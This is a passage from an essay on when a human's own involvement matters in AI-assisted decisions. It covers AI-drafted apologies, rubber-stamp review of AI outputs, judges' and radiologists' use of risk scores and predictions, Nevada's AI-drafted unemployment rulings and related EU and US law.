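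This obligation can also be outweighed by something more important. If Jamie's own messages would have ended the relationship, Kia may be glad of the ones that saved it. Battisti stresses that better results don't remove the obligation, but an apology can fall short of what Jamie owed and still be better than a message that ends the relationship.

### A hired writer disappoints too

After a shooting at Michigan State University, administrators at Vanderbilt University sent their own students a letter of support written with ChatGPT. When people found out, they were so upset that the university apologised. Weirich points out that the wording was unobjectionable, and that the usual procedure isn't very different. Someone in the administration looks up similar letters and drafts another, which colleagues check and lightly edit.

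A human writer wouldn't necessarily have helped. The recipient could reasonably be disappointed if a teenager got his mother to write an apology for him, or if a university paid a freelancer to express its sympathy. Weirich argues that these writers, like ChatGPT, are outside the relationship they are writing for. A message can also disappoint when the right person wrote it but wasn't thinking of the recipient, as when your boyfriend sends you a beautiful love letter and you discover that he wrote it for his previous girlfriend.

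If a company employed people to write apologies by hand, Kia would be no better off with one of those than with one from ChatGPT. A rule that a human must always be involved wouldn't help her, because she lacks Jamie's involvement in particular. The case therefore supports a claim against a particular person rather than a right to a *human* decision, and a stranger can't meet that claim any better than a program can.

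A survey gives this some support. In *What if I Use Help for This?*, Wei, Kang and Liu asked 114 Americans about 25 things people do to keep up a friendship, such as recommending a film or painting a picture. Each person considered three of them and rated how inappropriate it would be for a close friend to get help, either from an AI system or from people in an online community such as Reddit. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 4.02 for AI help and 3.78 for human help. The two ratings also tended to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.81 out of a maximum of 1.

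The correlation probably exaggerates the similarity, because people answered nearly identical questions about the two kinds of help, and some will have objected to everything or to nothing. People might also think differently about help from a sister than about help from strangers on Reddit. But if people objected to machines as such, we would expect a much wider gap than a quarter of a point.

Wei and colleagues also found that people objected more strongly to help with activities they thought called for sincere effort or personal judgement, although the correlations were fairly weak (0.22 and 0.27). People were more relaxed about advice on setting financial goals, with average ratings of 3.00 for AI and 3.39 for human help. Only 10 to 16 people rated each activity, so the difference between the two averages means little. The study appeared in 2023, and people who now use chatbots every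 day might answer differently.

### Four uses of AI

Jamie let a program draft the words, which is only one of the ways to involve AI in a relationship. A person can also ask it for advice, let it decide what to do, or have it as the companion. These uses raise different questions, and the answers also depend on the act:

| Use of AI | Apology | Break-up | Wedding vow | Birthday reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
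| Asking advice | Can help you see what you did | Can help you see what you want | Can help you think about what you are promising | Does the job of a diary |
| Drafting the words | Takes over much of what apologising involves | May make the message kinder, or more evasive | Harmless if you openly borrow the words | Fine for a colleague, rather thin for your mother |
| Deciding | You say sorry because a program told you to | You may have no reasons of your own to give | You haven't decided to promise anything | The greeting goes out without your knowledge |
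| Being the companion | Its apology costs it nothing | You can leave without hurting it, as far as anyone knows | Its maker can withdraw it at any time | It can greet every user on the right date |

*Advice* is the least troubling. Battisti sees nothing wrong with using ChatGPT to understand your feelings before you face your partner, provided it helps you think and doesn't tell you what to say. He calls this help Socratic. That condition seems too strict for some break-ups. A woman whose partner hits her may need a person or an AI to tell her plainly to leave and how to do it safely. She doesn't owe him a farewell in her own words, because that obligation comes from intimacy and trust, which he has destroyed.

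*Drafting* looks different in a wedding vow. Couples who marry in a traditional ceremony often repeat words that somebody wrote centuries ago, and nobody thinks less of their promises. Each of them only has to make the promise in person. But if a bride announces that she has written her own vows, she offers the words as hers too, and the groom has reason to mind if ChatGPT wrote them. This suggests that whether a person must write the words depends on whether they present them as their own, so the same text can be fine in one ceremony and disappointing in another.

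An apology is harder to treat as a form of words. A child can say "I'm sorry" because her mother tells her to, and children may learn to apologise this way, but we don't yet take it as a sign that she understands what she did. An adult who sends a program's account of why he was wrong may not understand what he did any better than the child does. He may not even fully understand the account, as Battisti observes of Jamie.

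Letting a program decide does the most damage in a break-up. Tasioulas thought that we have reason to choose a partner for ourselves even when somebody else would choose better, and the same is presumably true of leaving one. But the person left behind also has an interest in her partner making the decision himself. She will want to know why he is leaving, and "the program went through our messages and thought I'd be happier" gives her no one to argue with. He could adopt the program's reasons and defend them as his own, but then he would have made part of the decision himself.

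A program could affect a relationship even if it always advised staying. Philosophers who write about friendship ask whether it is permissible to "trade up" when somebody better comes along. Stocker, in a note, gives the example of a person who often checks whether a relationship with someone else would be better than his present one. Anyone who had an assistant review his options every month would be doing the same. His partner might hate to learn about the reviews, even if the assistant recommended staying every time.

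There is little wrong with some uses, such as a birthday reminder. People have long used paper diaries and websites to keep track of dates, and someone who sees a reminder and then rings her brother has still chosen to ring him. But if the assistant also writes the message and sends it while she is asleep, all her brother receives from her is the result of a setting she once switched on. She did think of him when she set it up, though perhaps only as one name on a list.

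*Companions* are programs such as Replika, which talk with their users as a friend or partner would. Battisti notes research suggesting that they may reduce loneliness, and that people may find it easier to confide in something that can't judge them. These are real benefits, particularly for someone with nobody to talk to, but a companion can't easily provide what Smith also failed to provide, concern for this particular person for his own sake. Whether a machine could have such concern depends on whether it could be a moral agent. A simpler difficulty is that a companion program will talk to anyone who opens an account, whereas your friend chose to spend her time with you when she could have spent it with other people.

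### Partners, parents, friends and acquaintances

The closer two people are, the more of their dealings seem to call for authentic conduct, but closeness isn't the only factor. Parents are very close to their young children, yet much of what they owe them is outcome-based. A baby with a fever needs the right dose of medicine, and a mother would be making a mistake if she calculated it herself out of love when a reliable program could do it. As the child grows older, more of what he wants from her can come only from her. For example, he will want her to come and watch him play football, though he may not care where she got her explanation of fractions.

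Similar reasoning applies when the parent is the one who needs help. Suppose a man must choose a care home for his mother, who can no longer choose for herself. He can let a program compare inspection reports, staffing and costs, and if it judges these better than he does, he should probably give its recommendation a lot of weight. His mother has to live with the result, and her safety matters more than his feeling that he decided alone. He might still know something that no report contains, such as that she can't sleep without a window open. And once she has moved in, he can't meet his obligation to visit by sending someone else.

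Friends have fewer fixed duties to each other than partners or parents do, so more of what they give is optional, and the choice to give it counts for more. If a friend visits you in hospital, a good part of the pleasure is knowing that she didn't have to come. Having fewer duties also makes friends more tolerant of each other using a program for practical choices. If your friend asks a program which novel you might like, you will probably enjoy the book and may never think about how she found it. But if she asks it what she likes about you before giving a speech at your birthday party, you may well wonder why she couldn't answer that herself.

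Little of this applies to acquaintances. A colleague who uses ChatGPT to make an email more polite has given you a polite email, which is all you expected. Battisti thinks the relationship between a customer and a post office clerk is mainly instrumental in the same way. The Vanderbilt administrators hardly knew the students they were writing to, and nobody would have minded if they had used ChatGPT for a reminder about parking permits. But their letter offered sympathy after several people had died. That implied a closer relationship than they had with the students, and the implication looked false once people learned they had used ChatGPT.

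### How people use AI in relationships, and how others react

People were already using AI in this way soon after chatbots became popular. In a January 2024 Pollfish survey that Battisti cites, 33 per cent of American men aged 18 to 34 and 14 per cent of women that age had asked ChatGPT for relationship advice. In a November 2023 survey of about 2,000 American workers, about 23 per cent used AI for written communication, including emails. These figures cover only relationship advice and communication at work, so they don't measure how many people let a program write their apologies. They are also nearly three years old and presumably higher now.

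Battisti also describes an experiment by Hohenstein and colleagues on algorithm-generated replies. These replies made conversations faster and more positive, and people rated each other as closer and more cooperative. But people thought less of partners they *suspected* of using the replies. This suggests that at least some people judged messages by more than their content.

The finding doesn't prove that people value authorship in itself. Someone who suspects the other person of using a machine may infer that they are bored or hiding something, and Battisti's discussion of Jamie shows how many separate complaints one message can provoke. We also can't learn much from this kind of experiment about the person who never suspects. She is content, as you would have been if Smith had kept quiet about his duty. Whether she has lost anything depends on what a friend's message is worth, which we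 can't determine from her satisfaction.

### Advisers, greeting cards and people who can't find the words

People have always had help with their relationships. They ask their sisters what to write, copy lines from poems and buy cards with verses inside. If none of this is wrong, it may seem unfair to object to a program that gives the same help.

Battisti would also object to some of the older practices. He accepts a friend helping Jamie think, but if the friend tells Jamie what to write, Kia gets words from someone outside the relationship. This is consistent, but it goes too far if it covers all direct advice. A friend who reads Jamie's draft and says "you haven't actually said sorry" has told Jamie what to write, and has probably made the apology more sincere. Battisti's stronger point is that AI makes such help easy to get and constantly available, since friends get tired or refuse and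 a program rarely does. But that is a prediction about how often people will avoid doing things themselves, and doesn't make any single use worse.

Jamie gives too little weight to a difference between greeting cards and his messages. Everybody can see that the manufacturer wrote the card's verse. The sender chose the card, signed it and perhaps added a line, so the recipient knows what the sender contributed and how touched to be. When Jamie sends Kia a message from ChatGPT, she can't tell which part is his. So disclosure matters, because even if admitting that he used ChatGPT wouldn't have made Jamie's apology complete, Kia would at least have known that he hadn't written it all himself.

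Using help can also be a way of caring. Battisti mentions that a translation program may let couples who don't share a first language have an argument and settle it. For him, the amount of help matters, and correcting someone's grammar is very different from writing the message. He isn't a native English speaker himself and used ChatGPT to check drafts of his paper for typing errors, which few people would say made its argument any less his.

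The hardest reply to answer is that some people can't find the words alone. Weirich notes that some neurodivergent people, such as autistic people, are more comfortable when everyone openly acknowledges the scripts that social life relies on. Insisting on spontaneous eloquence puts them at a disadvantage, and most of us use scripts anyway. People with a history of trauma may find it painful even to think about how to console someone. And someone who feels her own words aren't good enough may look for better ones because she thinks the other person deserves them.

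In such cases the alternative to an assisted letter may be no letter. A woman whose neighbour has just lost her husband might sit in front of a blank page for a week and then be too embarrassed to write. If a program gives her three drafts, she may reject two because they sound nothing like the man she knew, and keep the third after adding something the program couldn't have known, that he once spent a whole Sunday getting her cat off the roof. The widow would much rather have that letter than no letter, and she might not mind who wrote the rest.

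## How much a human must do in an AI-assisted decision

The neighbour left most of the writing to a program, but she chose the draft and added to it, so the letter was still hers in the way that mattered to the widow. Judges, doctors and officials who use AI also do only part of the work. Someone who signs a page without reading it is still involved, so if it matters that a human decides, some parts of the work must matter more than others.

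### From setting the rules to delivering the result

A person can deliberate about a case with the machine's advice, review what the machine proposes, set the rules it follows, deliver the result to the person affected, or just sign it. That is roughly their order of importance when a decision punishes someone or refuses him something he needs:

| What the person does | Recognition | Reciprocity | Blame | Acting for another's sake |
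|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberates with the machine's advice | Survives if she considers the person affected | Survives, since she applies the law to him herself | Survives, since she judges how serious the wrong was | Survives, as when a friend takes advice and then decides |
| Reviews the machine's proposal | Survives if she studies the case as well as the draft | Survives if she is free to reject the draft | Survives if she agrees with the severity | Largely survives, as in the letter to the widow |
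| Sets the rules in advance | Lost, since she never considers him | Survives in part, between citizens and lawmakers | Covers a type of offence, not this one | Weak, as in an automatic birthday greeting |
| Delivers the result | A little survives in how she treats him | Mostly lost, since she can't answer for the result | She can express it but can't reconsider it | A little survives, since she gives her time |
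| Signs it | Lost | Lost | Exists only on paper | Lost |

Deliberating ranks above reviewing because a judge who deliberates starts by asking what this burglar deserves. She treats the program's suggestion of 20 months as one thing to consider, while a judge who reviews starts from that figure and asks whether anything is wrong with it. The reviewing judge could come much closer to deliberating by reading the file and choosing her own figure before she looks at the program's.

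Someone who sets the rules has far more power than any judge, since one cut-off can settle thousands of cases, but she uses that power before she has heard of the burglar. Adding a court officer who kindly explains the sentence doesn't solve this problem, because neither the officer nor the committee that wrote the rules has considered whether this burglar should get it.

At least one person must consider the case itself, and her conclusions must be able to change the result. Suppose a clerk mistakenly swaps the program's recommendations for a first-time burglar and a violent robber. A judge who is exercising judgement will notice that the sentences don't fit. If a judge would have approved the recommendations whether or not they had been swapped, her role is *nominal participation*, the formal approval of a machine's output without exercising judgement on it.

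Australian courts have drawn a similar line for ministers who rely on their staff. *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* (Pasquale, 2025) discusses *Tickner v Chapman*, in which a minister relied on a summary of representations he had to consider about land that First Nations women held sacred. The judges held that he could get help finding out what the documents said, but had to apply his own mind to them. In a later case, *Carrascalao*, the Federal Court held that 43 minutes wasn't long enough for a minister to consider more than 700 pages of material on whether to cancel two people's visas.

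Pasquale concludes that officials have a duty to do some thinking themselves. He rejects the idea that a language model is just another clerk, because a clerk has some experience of the world the case is about. The Australian rule doesn't depend on whether the help comes from a person or a program. A minister could use a program to help find the important pages, but adopting even a brilliant human assistant's view without reading it would count against him.

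### The official who approves everything unread

An official has 200 recommendations on benefit claims to approve in a four-hour morning, which gives him 72 seconds for each. He selects all 200 at once and clicks "approve".

Because he never changes anything, every claimant gets what the program alone would have given her. His involvement therefore has no instrumental value in these cases, and it is hard to find any inherent value either. He hasn't considered what a refusal will do to anyone, and he can only explain one to a claimant by reading out reasons he is seeing for the first time.

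A claimant can reasonably hope that the official will do better only if he has time to read the files and some reason to do it. At 72 seconds a file, his employer doesn't seem to expect him to read them. This weakens the possible defence that he could have read them, and that a system with a person in it at least leaves room for him to do better. Tasioulas made a similar point about disappointing human judges.

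A better defence is that he has tested the program. Suppose he spent last month deciding 500 old claims himself, and the program's decisions matched his on 495 and he came to accept its answers on the other five. His approval now rests on real judgement, but about the program rather than each claim. That seems good enough for routine refunds, but less adequate when the program refuses a woman's claim because it finds that her employer sacked her for stealing, since nobody has considered whether she stole anything. Pasquale notes that the law professor Adam Samaha has defended some rubber-stamping, on the basis of its results, as a tolerable way to get good decisions cheaply.

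Having a person approve files unread can be worse than openly letting a machine decide. A claimant who believes a person has weighed her case may give up when she should appeal, and the public may think a safeguard exists when it doesn't. In *Humanwashing* (2026), the title term, modelled on "greenwashing", means using reassuring language about humans "in the loop" to present a system favourably while leaving out awkward facts about it.

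The official is also useful to his employer if the program makes a terrible mistake, because he can take the blame for a failure he had little control over. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in his position a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

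In 2018, for example, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was partly to blame, but her job was to watch a car that rarely needed her, and people are bad at staying alert in jobs like that. *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* (Clyde, 2021) describes social media moderators similarly. Software chooses which posts they see, managers hurry them, and companies expect them to take responsibility for decisions without giving them any power.

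A reviewer can fairly be blamed only if he had time to read the case, information that would have revealed the mistake, authority to reject the AI's output, and no reason to fear doing so. Without these, blaming him wrongs him too, and his presence does nothing for the claimant. The same problem arises with the imaginary minister who answered for every sentence without hearing about the burglar.

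### What judges do with risk scores

Real judges mostly don't behave like this official. In the early 2000s, Virginia's courts began giving judges risk scores for people convicted of non-violent felonies. A low score came with a recommendation against jail or prison, which the judge could ignore. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared offenders who scored just below and just above the cut-off, and so were very similar apart from the recommendation. Those just below it were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter.

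The scores influenced judges without replacing their judgement. Judges diverted fewer than half of the offenders whom the program recommended for diversion, and they seemed to use the scores less over time. They were also systematically lenient towards young defendants, whom the program rated as risky because youth is one of the best predictors of reoffending. If judges had followed every recommendation, young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older ones, but it rose by only 4.

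Courts have long treated youth as a reason to blame someone less, so these judges were apparently acting in line with the expressive theory of punishment when they weighed what the offender deserved against a prediction of what he would do. But the same freedom let them treat white defendants with high scores more leniently than black defendants with the same scores. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the scores reduced reoffending. In the journal version of their paper (2024), they estimate that strictly following the program would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young.

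Judges may also use a program to shield themselves from blame. Virginia introduced a separate score for sex offenders that could only justify longer sentences, yet their sentences fell on average. One of Stevenson and Doleac's explanations is that judges were more willing to be lenient when an offender had a low score, because the score protected them from political attack if the offender committed another crime. If so, this is the reverse of the crumple zone, because blame shifts from the human to the machine.

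*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, which gives a cleaner test of how risk scores affect errors. At first hearings, judges chose between releasing people on a signature and requiring cash bail. The trial covered 1,891 cases, according to *Man and Machine*, a review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026). Judges who received the risk assessment's recommendations followed them 70 per cent of the time, but their error rates didn't differ significantly from those of judges without them. The judges would have made many of the same decisions anyway, so the 70 per cent figure doesn't measure how much they deferred to the recommendations.

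Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign in this literature that judges over-rely on such tools. That is reassuring, but most of the evidence concerns simple scores in a few American courts. A judge who receives a score still has to work out a sentence and write her reasons. A finished judgment already contains both, so it is probably harder to disregard than a score.

### What radiologists do with predictions

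In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays with or without an AI prediction, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists. Seeing the patient's history improved the radiologists' accuracy on average, but seeing the AI's predictions didn't, even though the AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the participants.

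The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's predictions, but gave those predictions too little weight compared with their own opinion. They also treated the two as independent evidence, even though both came largely from the same X-ray. The predictions improved their answers when the AI was very confident and made them worse when it was unsure. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone.

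In another experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists relied too much on wrong suggestions from a supposed AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that their accuracy on mammograms fell from about 80 per cent to between 20 and 45 per cent. Experience reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

A hospital can't easily tell from its records whether its radiologists are exercising judgement. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists who read 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the clots the AI flagged in its first year of use and 12 per cent in its second. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking.

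The same study recorded how often radiologists moved their cursor over the AI's alerts, a rough sign of attention. One group did so for 8 per cent of alerts and another for 45 per cent, but both agreed with the AI's positive findings 81 per cent of the time. The researchers suggest that the first group mostly bypassed the AI while the second actively checked it. An agreement rate is therefore a poor guide to whether anyone is thinking, and a manager who wanted to catch the official with 200 files would need to look at how he reached his approvals.

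### The price of taking part

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences in *Hedges' g*, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (*g* = –0.23). The combination did better than both when the human alone was better than the AI, (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = –0.54).

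One set of experiments shows the pattern in percentages:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the machine. Human involvement improved the results in the bird task, so the case for it there doesn't depend on human decisions having inherent significance. In the review task, people made the final decision and got four fewer answers right in every hundred than the machine alone would have. If these were benefit claims, giving a human the final say would mean wrong decisions for four more claimants in every hundred.

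The official who approves everything unread would have avoided those four mistakes. This is awkward for anyone who values human judgement for its own sake, because where the machine is better, a reviewer who really exercises judgement will sometimes overrule it and, on average, make the results worse. A reviewer who never overrules it does no harm but gives the claimant nothing. On the weight model, having a person really decide means accepting the four mistakes, since nominal participation avoids them only by leaving the decision to the machine.

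Newer systems haven't changed the overall pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (–0.35). The exact size of the second figure is uncertain, because it rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage of the automated process. The pattern is more credible, though, because the two analyses agree despite covering almost entirely different studies.

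Combinations of people and AI did better in the newer analysis when each handled different parts of a task. This finding is exploratory, but it suggests a way to keep a human involved with less loss of accuracy. A court could leave predicting reoffending entirely to a program and deciding what the offender deserves entirely to the judge, so that she no longer second-guesses the program on the part it does better. She would still have to decide how much weight to give the prediction, and Stern's warning that courts can't neatly separate risk from the other questions in sentencing would still apply.

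Better machines may also make people less attentive. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a study by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read CVs less carefully and made worse choices than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. If this is typical, a reviewer who exercises judgement today could be a reviewer in name only in a few years, even if the rules don't change.

### Nevada's unemployment appeals

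These problems also arise in Nevada's unemployment appeals. When the state refuses someone benefits, they can appeal to a referee, who decides after a hearing. In a new system, a Google program reads the transcript and documents, applies Nevada law and drafts the ruling, which a referee must sign. According to a March Associated Press report in Arab Times, *Nevada to use AI for unemployment appeals, some lawmakers skeptical* (2026), the state was introducing the tool after delays over its accuracy, at a total cost of $2.6 million.

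According to Pasquale, officials expect a ruling to take five minutes instead of three hours. The Nevada Independent reports that in tests the program sometimes cited the wrong law or missed documents, and that the agency's director said the agency had fixed these faults. The contract requires the program to get nine out of ten decisions right, as judged by state workers, according to Carson Now.

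At exactly that standard, ten of every 100 drafts would be wrong. A referee who caught half of them would still sign five wrong rulings. Whether that is an improvement depends on how often referees make mistakes unaided. But five minutes is very little time to find an error that depends on page 60 of a transcript. If the referee spent an hour on each draft, the state would still save two hours a case.

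Whether a referee's participation is nominal depends partly on whether she held the hearing. A referee who has listened to a claimant for an hour may already know what she thinks and can quickly see whether the draft matches her view, but one who first learns of the case from the draft can't make that comparison. The state could make this comparison more reliable by having referees record a provisional decision before they open the draft, which would take a few minutes.

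The procedure also makes agreeing easier than disagreeing. A referee who accepts the draft only has to sign it, while one who rejects it has to revise it, and the agency then investigates the discrepancy. The investigation may reveal a fault in the program, but a busy referee could easily see it as a penalty. The agency could reduce the incentive to agree by also investigating a random sample of agreements.

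A bad review may be difficult to correct later. Experts whom Pasquale cites warn that a Nevada district court can't substitute its own judgement for the referee's. This deference makes sense if the referee has weighed the evidence, but if she has only signed a draft, the court defers to a judgement that nobody made. Claimants also may not know that they have anything to complain about. According to *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion piece in The Nevada Independent, they may never learn that AI wrote their ruling, and they can't opt out.

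### What the law requires

Imagining that machines never made mistakes helps show which kind of value a law protects. Rules that exist only to catch errors would have no purpose, while rules that protect something inherently valuable would be as important as they are now.

Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation is hard to classify. The right it gives has exceptions, and a machine alone may decide if this is necessary for a contract, if the law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. Being heard might matter even if the machine were perfect. But Clyde points out that the article sets no standard for the human review, so a company could try to get around the article by employing someone like our official. European regulators try to prevent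 this with guidance that excludes token gestures and requires a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision.

In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice closed another gap. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, for how likely the person was to meet their payments. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had no protection, because SCHUFA would not have counted as deciding anything and the bank couldn't explain the score. Much like the test of the swapped files, this approach depends on what settled the result rather than who formally decided, though the court left the meaning of "strongly" open.

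In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of the conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The new wording would also make clear that a company can rely on the exception for contracts even if a human could have made the decision. That would make it harder to read the article as protecting the inherent value of having a human decide. The proposal is separate from the EU's omnibus law on AI, which took effect in July 2026.

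The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively, which includes understanding a system's limits, watching for their own tendency to over-rely on it, and being able to override or stop it. The stated aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so the duty is mostly instrumental. The act's preamble adds that AI may support judges but must not replace them, and that final decisions must remain a "human-driven activity". That requirement would make sense even if machines were perfect, but a preamble only guides how courts read the binding articles. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the omnibus postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The earlier date covers systems that help courts apply the law, and the later one covers AI built into regulated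 products.

The leading American case on risk scores in sentencing is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Eric Loomis had received six years in prison after the COMPAS program rated him a high risk. He argued that he couldn't challenge a secret formula, and that it judged him as a member of a group. The court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use such scores. A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and judges must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. The report containing the score must also include a warning about the score's weaknesses.

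The warnings are instrumental, but the demand for independent reasons could protect something more, because it requires the judge to have a justification for the sentence that she can defend as her own. However, a judge who was persuaded by the score can easily meet this demand on paper by citing the seriousness of the offence and the offender's record, which are available in almost every case.

Virginia passed a firmer rule in 2025. It requires the responsible official to make any decision about bail, prosecution, sentencing, parole or the supervision of offenders, and it forbids making such a decision without a human's involvement. Since the rule has no exception for accurate machines, it is the best candidate here for a law that protects the inherent significance of a human deciding. But legislators may have passed it because they feared errors, and "involvement" is a low standard. Virginia's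 judges seem to have exceeded that standard for years by setting aside recommendations to lock up young offenders.

California's law on health insurance, in force since January 2025, is more specific about what the human must do. Only a doctor or another qualified professional may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, after considering the patient's own history and circumstances. An insurer can still let a program approve treatment. Someone worried about results would design the law this way, because wrongful refusals hurt patients, while wrongful approvals mostly cost insurers money. But the law also fits the idea that we owe people more consideration when we refuse them something they may badly need.

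The requirement to consider the patient matters because a doctor's signature alone doesn't show that the doctor did so. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account, saying that the system sped up payment for routine procedures. If the figure is right, the 72 seconds that our official had for each file were 60 times as long.

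### Who gets a human

An institution that doesn't have time to consider every case properly has to choose how to divide the time it has. Suppose an office receives 1,000 appeals a month and its referees have 500 hours for them. They could spend 30 minutes on each appeal. If a proper decision takes three hours, they could instead decide 166 appeals properly and leave the other 834 to the program.

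The office could give referees the cases in which the program is least certain. This would probably prevent the most errors, and it resembles what Agarwal and colleagues recommend for X-rays. But no referee would then hear the case of a claimant whom the program confidently finds guilty of theft, although she faces the most serious accusation of any claimant. If recognition and blame are the reasons for having referees, her case should be among the first they hear.

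Another method is to let a machine decide first and have a human review the case if the person appeals. Crootof (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, describes such a plan in Estonia for claims of up to €7,000. This saves a lot of time because most people won't appeal. Some will be satisfied, but others will be ill, afraid of officials or unaware that they can appeal. The office could avoid this problem by following California's example and having a human review every refusal, even if nobody asks for it. If the program drafts 400 refusals among the 1,000 appeals, the office's referees can spend 75 minutes on each refusal.

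Money already affects who deals with a person rather than an AI system. Lévesque's *Analog Privilege* describes how elites avoid AI systems that supposedly apply to everyone. Affluent litigants hire human lawyers while others use cheap software, and social media companies give prominent users human review while automated filters remove other people's posts. Predictive systems may flag poor families who seek publicly funded mental health care as possible cases of child mistreatment, but families who pay a private therapist never enter those systems.

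This is unfair only where having a human is an advantage. Lévesque distinguishes escaping a harmful system, which is a form of power, from being excluded from a useful one, which is a disadvantage. A rich patient who pays for a radiologist to read her mammogram without AI may be buying a less accurate result. In court, a human judge could be worth having even if she were slightly less accurate than a program, and then people who got only the program would have good reason to complain.

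A court that charged for a human judge would also undermine one of the best reasons for having one. If human judges matter partly because they let citizens judge each other as equals, a burglar who couldn't afford the fee would see that he wasn't being treated quite as an equal. Giving everyone a shorter hearing, or assigning longer hearings by lottery, would treat him better. Hiring more judges would be better still, and Pasquale suggests a similar solution for ministers with too many cases to consider.

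## What explains the difference between the three cases

A patient who pays for a human radiologist may be wasting her money. But a defendant who can't have a human judge may lose something, and so may you if your friend lets a program decide whether to visit you. If we knew what separates these cases, we could say more about decisions that don't closely resemble any of them, such as choosing who gets a donated liver.

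### Six possible explanations

Any of the following might be what makes it matter, apart from better results, that a person decides:

- The decision turns on values and not only on facts.
- A lot is at stake for the person affected.
- The state is using its power over someone.
- The person deciding and the person affected have a relationship, for example as friends or fellow citizens.
- The choosing is part of the good, so a decision reached in another way would provide something different.
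- Several answers are equally eligible, and no reason settles which to pick.

An explanation fails if it would require a human where a machine seems good enough, or allow a machine where we think a person should decide. Our judgements about the cases could also be wrong, so this tests only whether an explanation fits those judgements and can't prove it right or wrong.

### Values, stakes and public power

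The contrast between facts and values does not fully explain the difference between the three cases. A scan raises a question of fact, while a judge and a friend have to decide what they ought to do. But a guilty verdict also answers a question of fact, and many people would still want a human to give it. Machines also make value judgements with little objection. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes a self-driving car whose software scores each possible path on criteria such as safety, comfort and progress, multiplies the scores by weights that engineers have set, and takes the path with the best total. Those weights distribute risk among the people on the road, yet even if a human could approve every turn of the wheel in time, it is hard to see what a cyclist would gain.

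The stakes explain the difference less well, since a missed cancer can kill someone, whereas a friend's visit takes up one afternoon. Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, rejects this explanation because we already let AI systems trade stocks, assess loans and drive cars. High stakes can even be a reason to use machines, since they make it more important to choose the best decision-maker. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues that we should hand most high-stakes decisions to AI once it is well tested and shares our values.

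Susienka gives the stakes a large role, but she also relies on the decision-maker's existing duties. The stakes probably affect how much it matters that a human decides, once something else makes it matter. A burglar facing three years in prison has more reason to want a human judge than someone facing a small fine, and Kia would mind a borrowed apology more after an affair than after a forgotten errand.

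Sentencing is an exercise of state power and diagnosis is not, but state power plays no part in friendship. The state also fines drivers on the evidence of a speed camera, and few of them feel that a human should have made the decision. If a supermarket's software classifies a cashier as a thief and dismisses her, she has much the same complaint as a defendant, although her employer is a private company. Being accused of wrongdoing seems to matter more than whether the state makes the accusation.

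### When no option is best

In some decisions the options serve different values and none is best overall, though some are worse than others. Philosophers call this *incommensurability*. Tasioulas gives the example of choosing an occupation. Teaching may suit someone better than surgery, but there needn't be one occupation that suits her best. He thinks this gives us good reason to leave such choices to humans, because people express and develop their characters by making them.

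Incommensurable options differ from equal ones. Kozlovski imagines someone torn between working as a musician and working as an accountant. If the two jobs were exactly equal, an extra $500 a year would make accountancy the better one. But she would probably still be torn even with the raise, so the jobs weren't exactly equal.

Public decisions can have this structure too. Wang describes a study in which Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of rules for allocating livers from dead donors. Sharing livers over a wider area gives the sickest patients a fairer chance wherever they live, but the organs spend longer in transit, which carries risks. The researchers could eliminate any rule that did worse on one measure and no better on the others, but they left the choice among the rest to policymakers.

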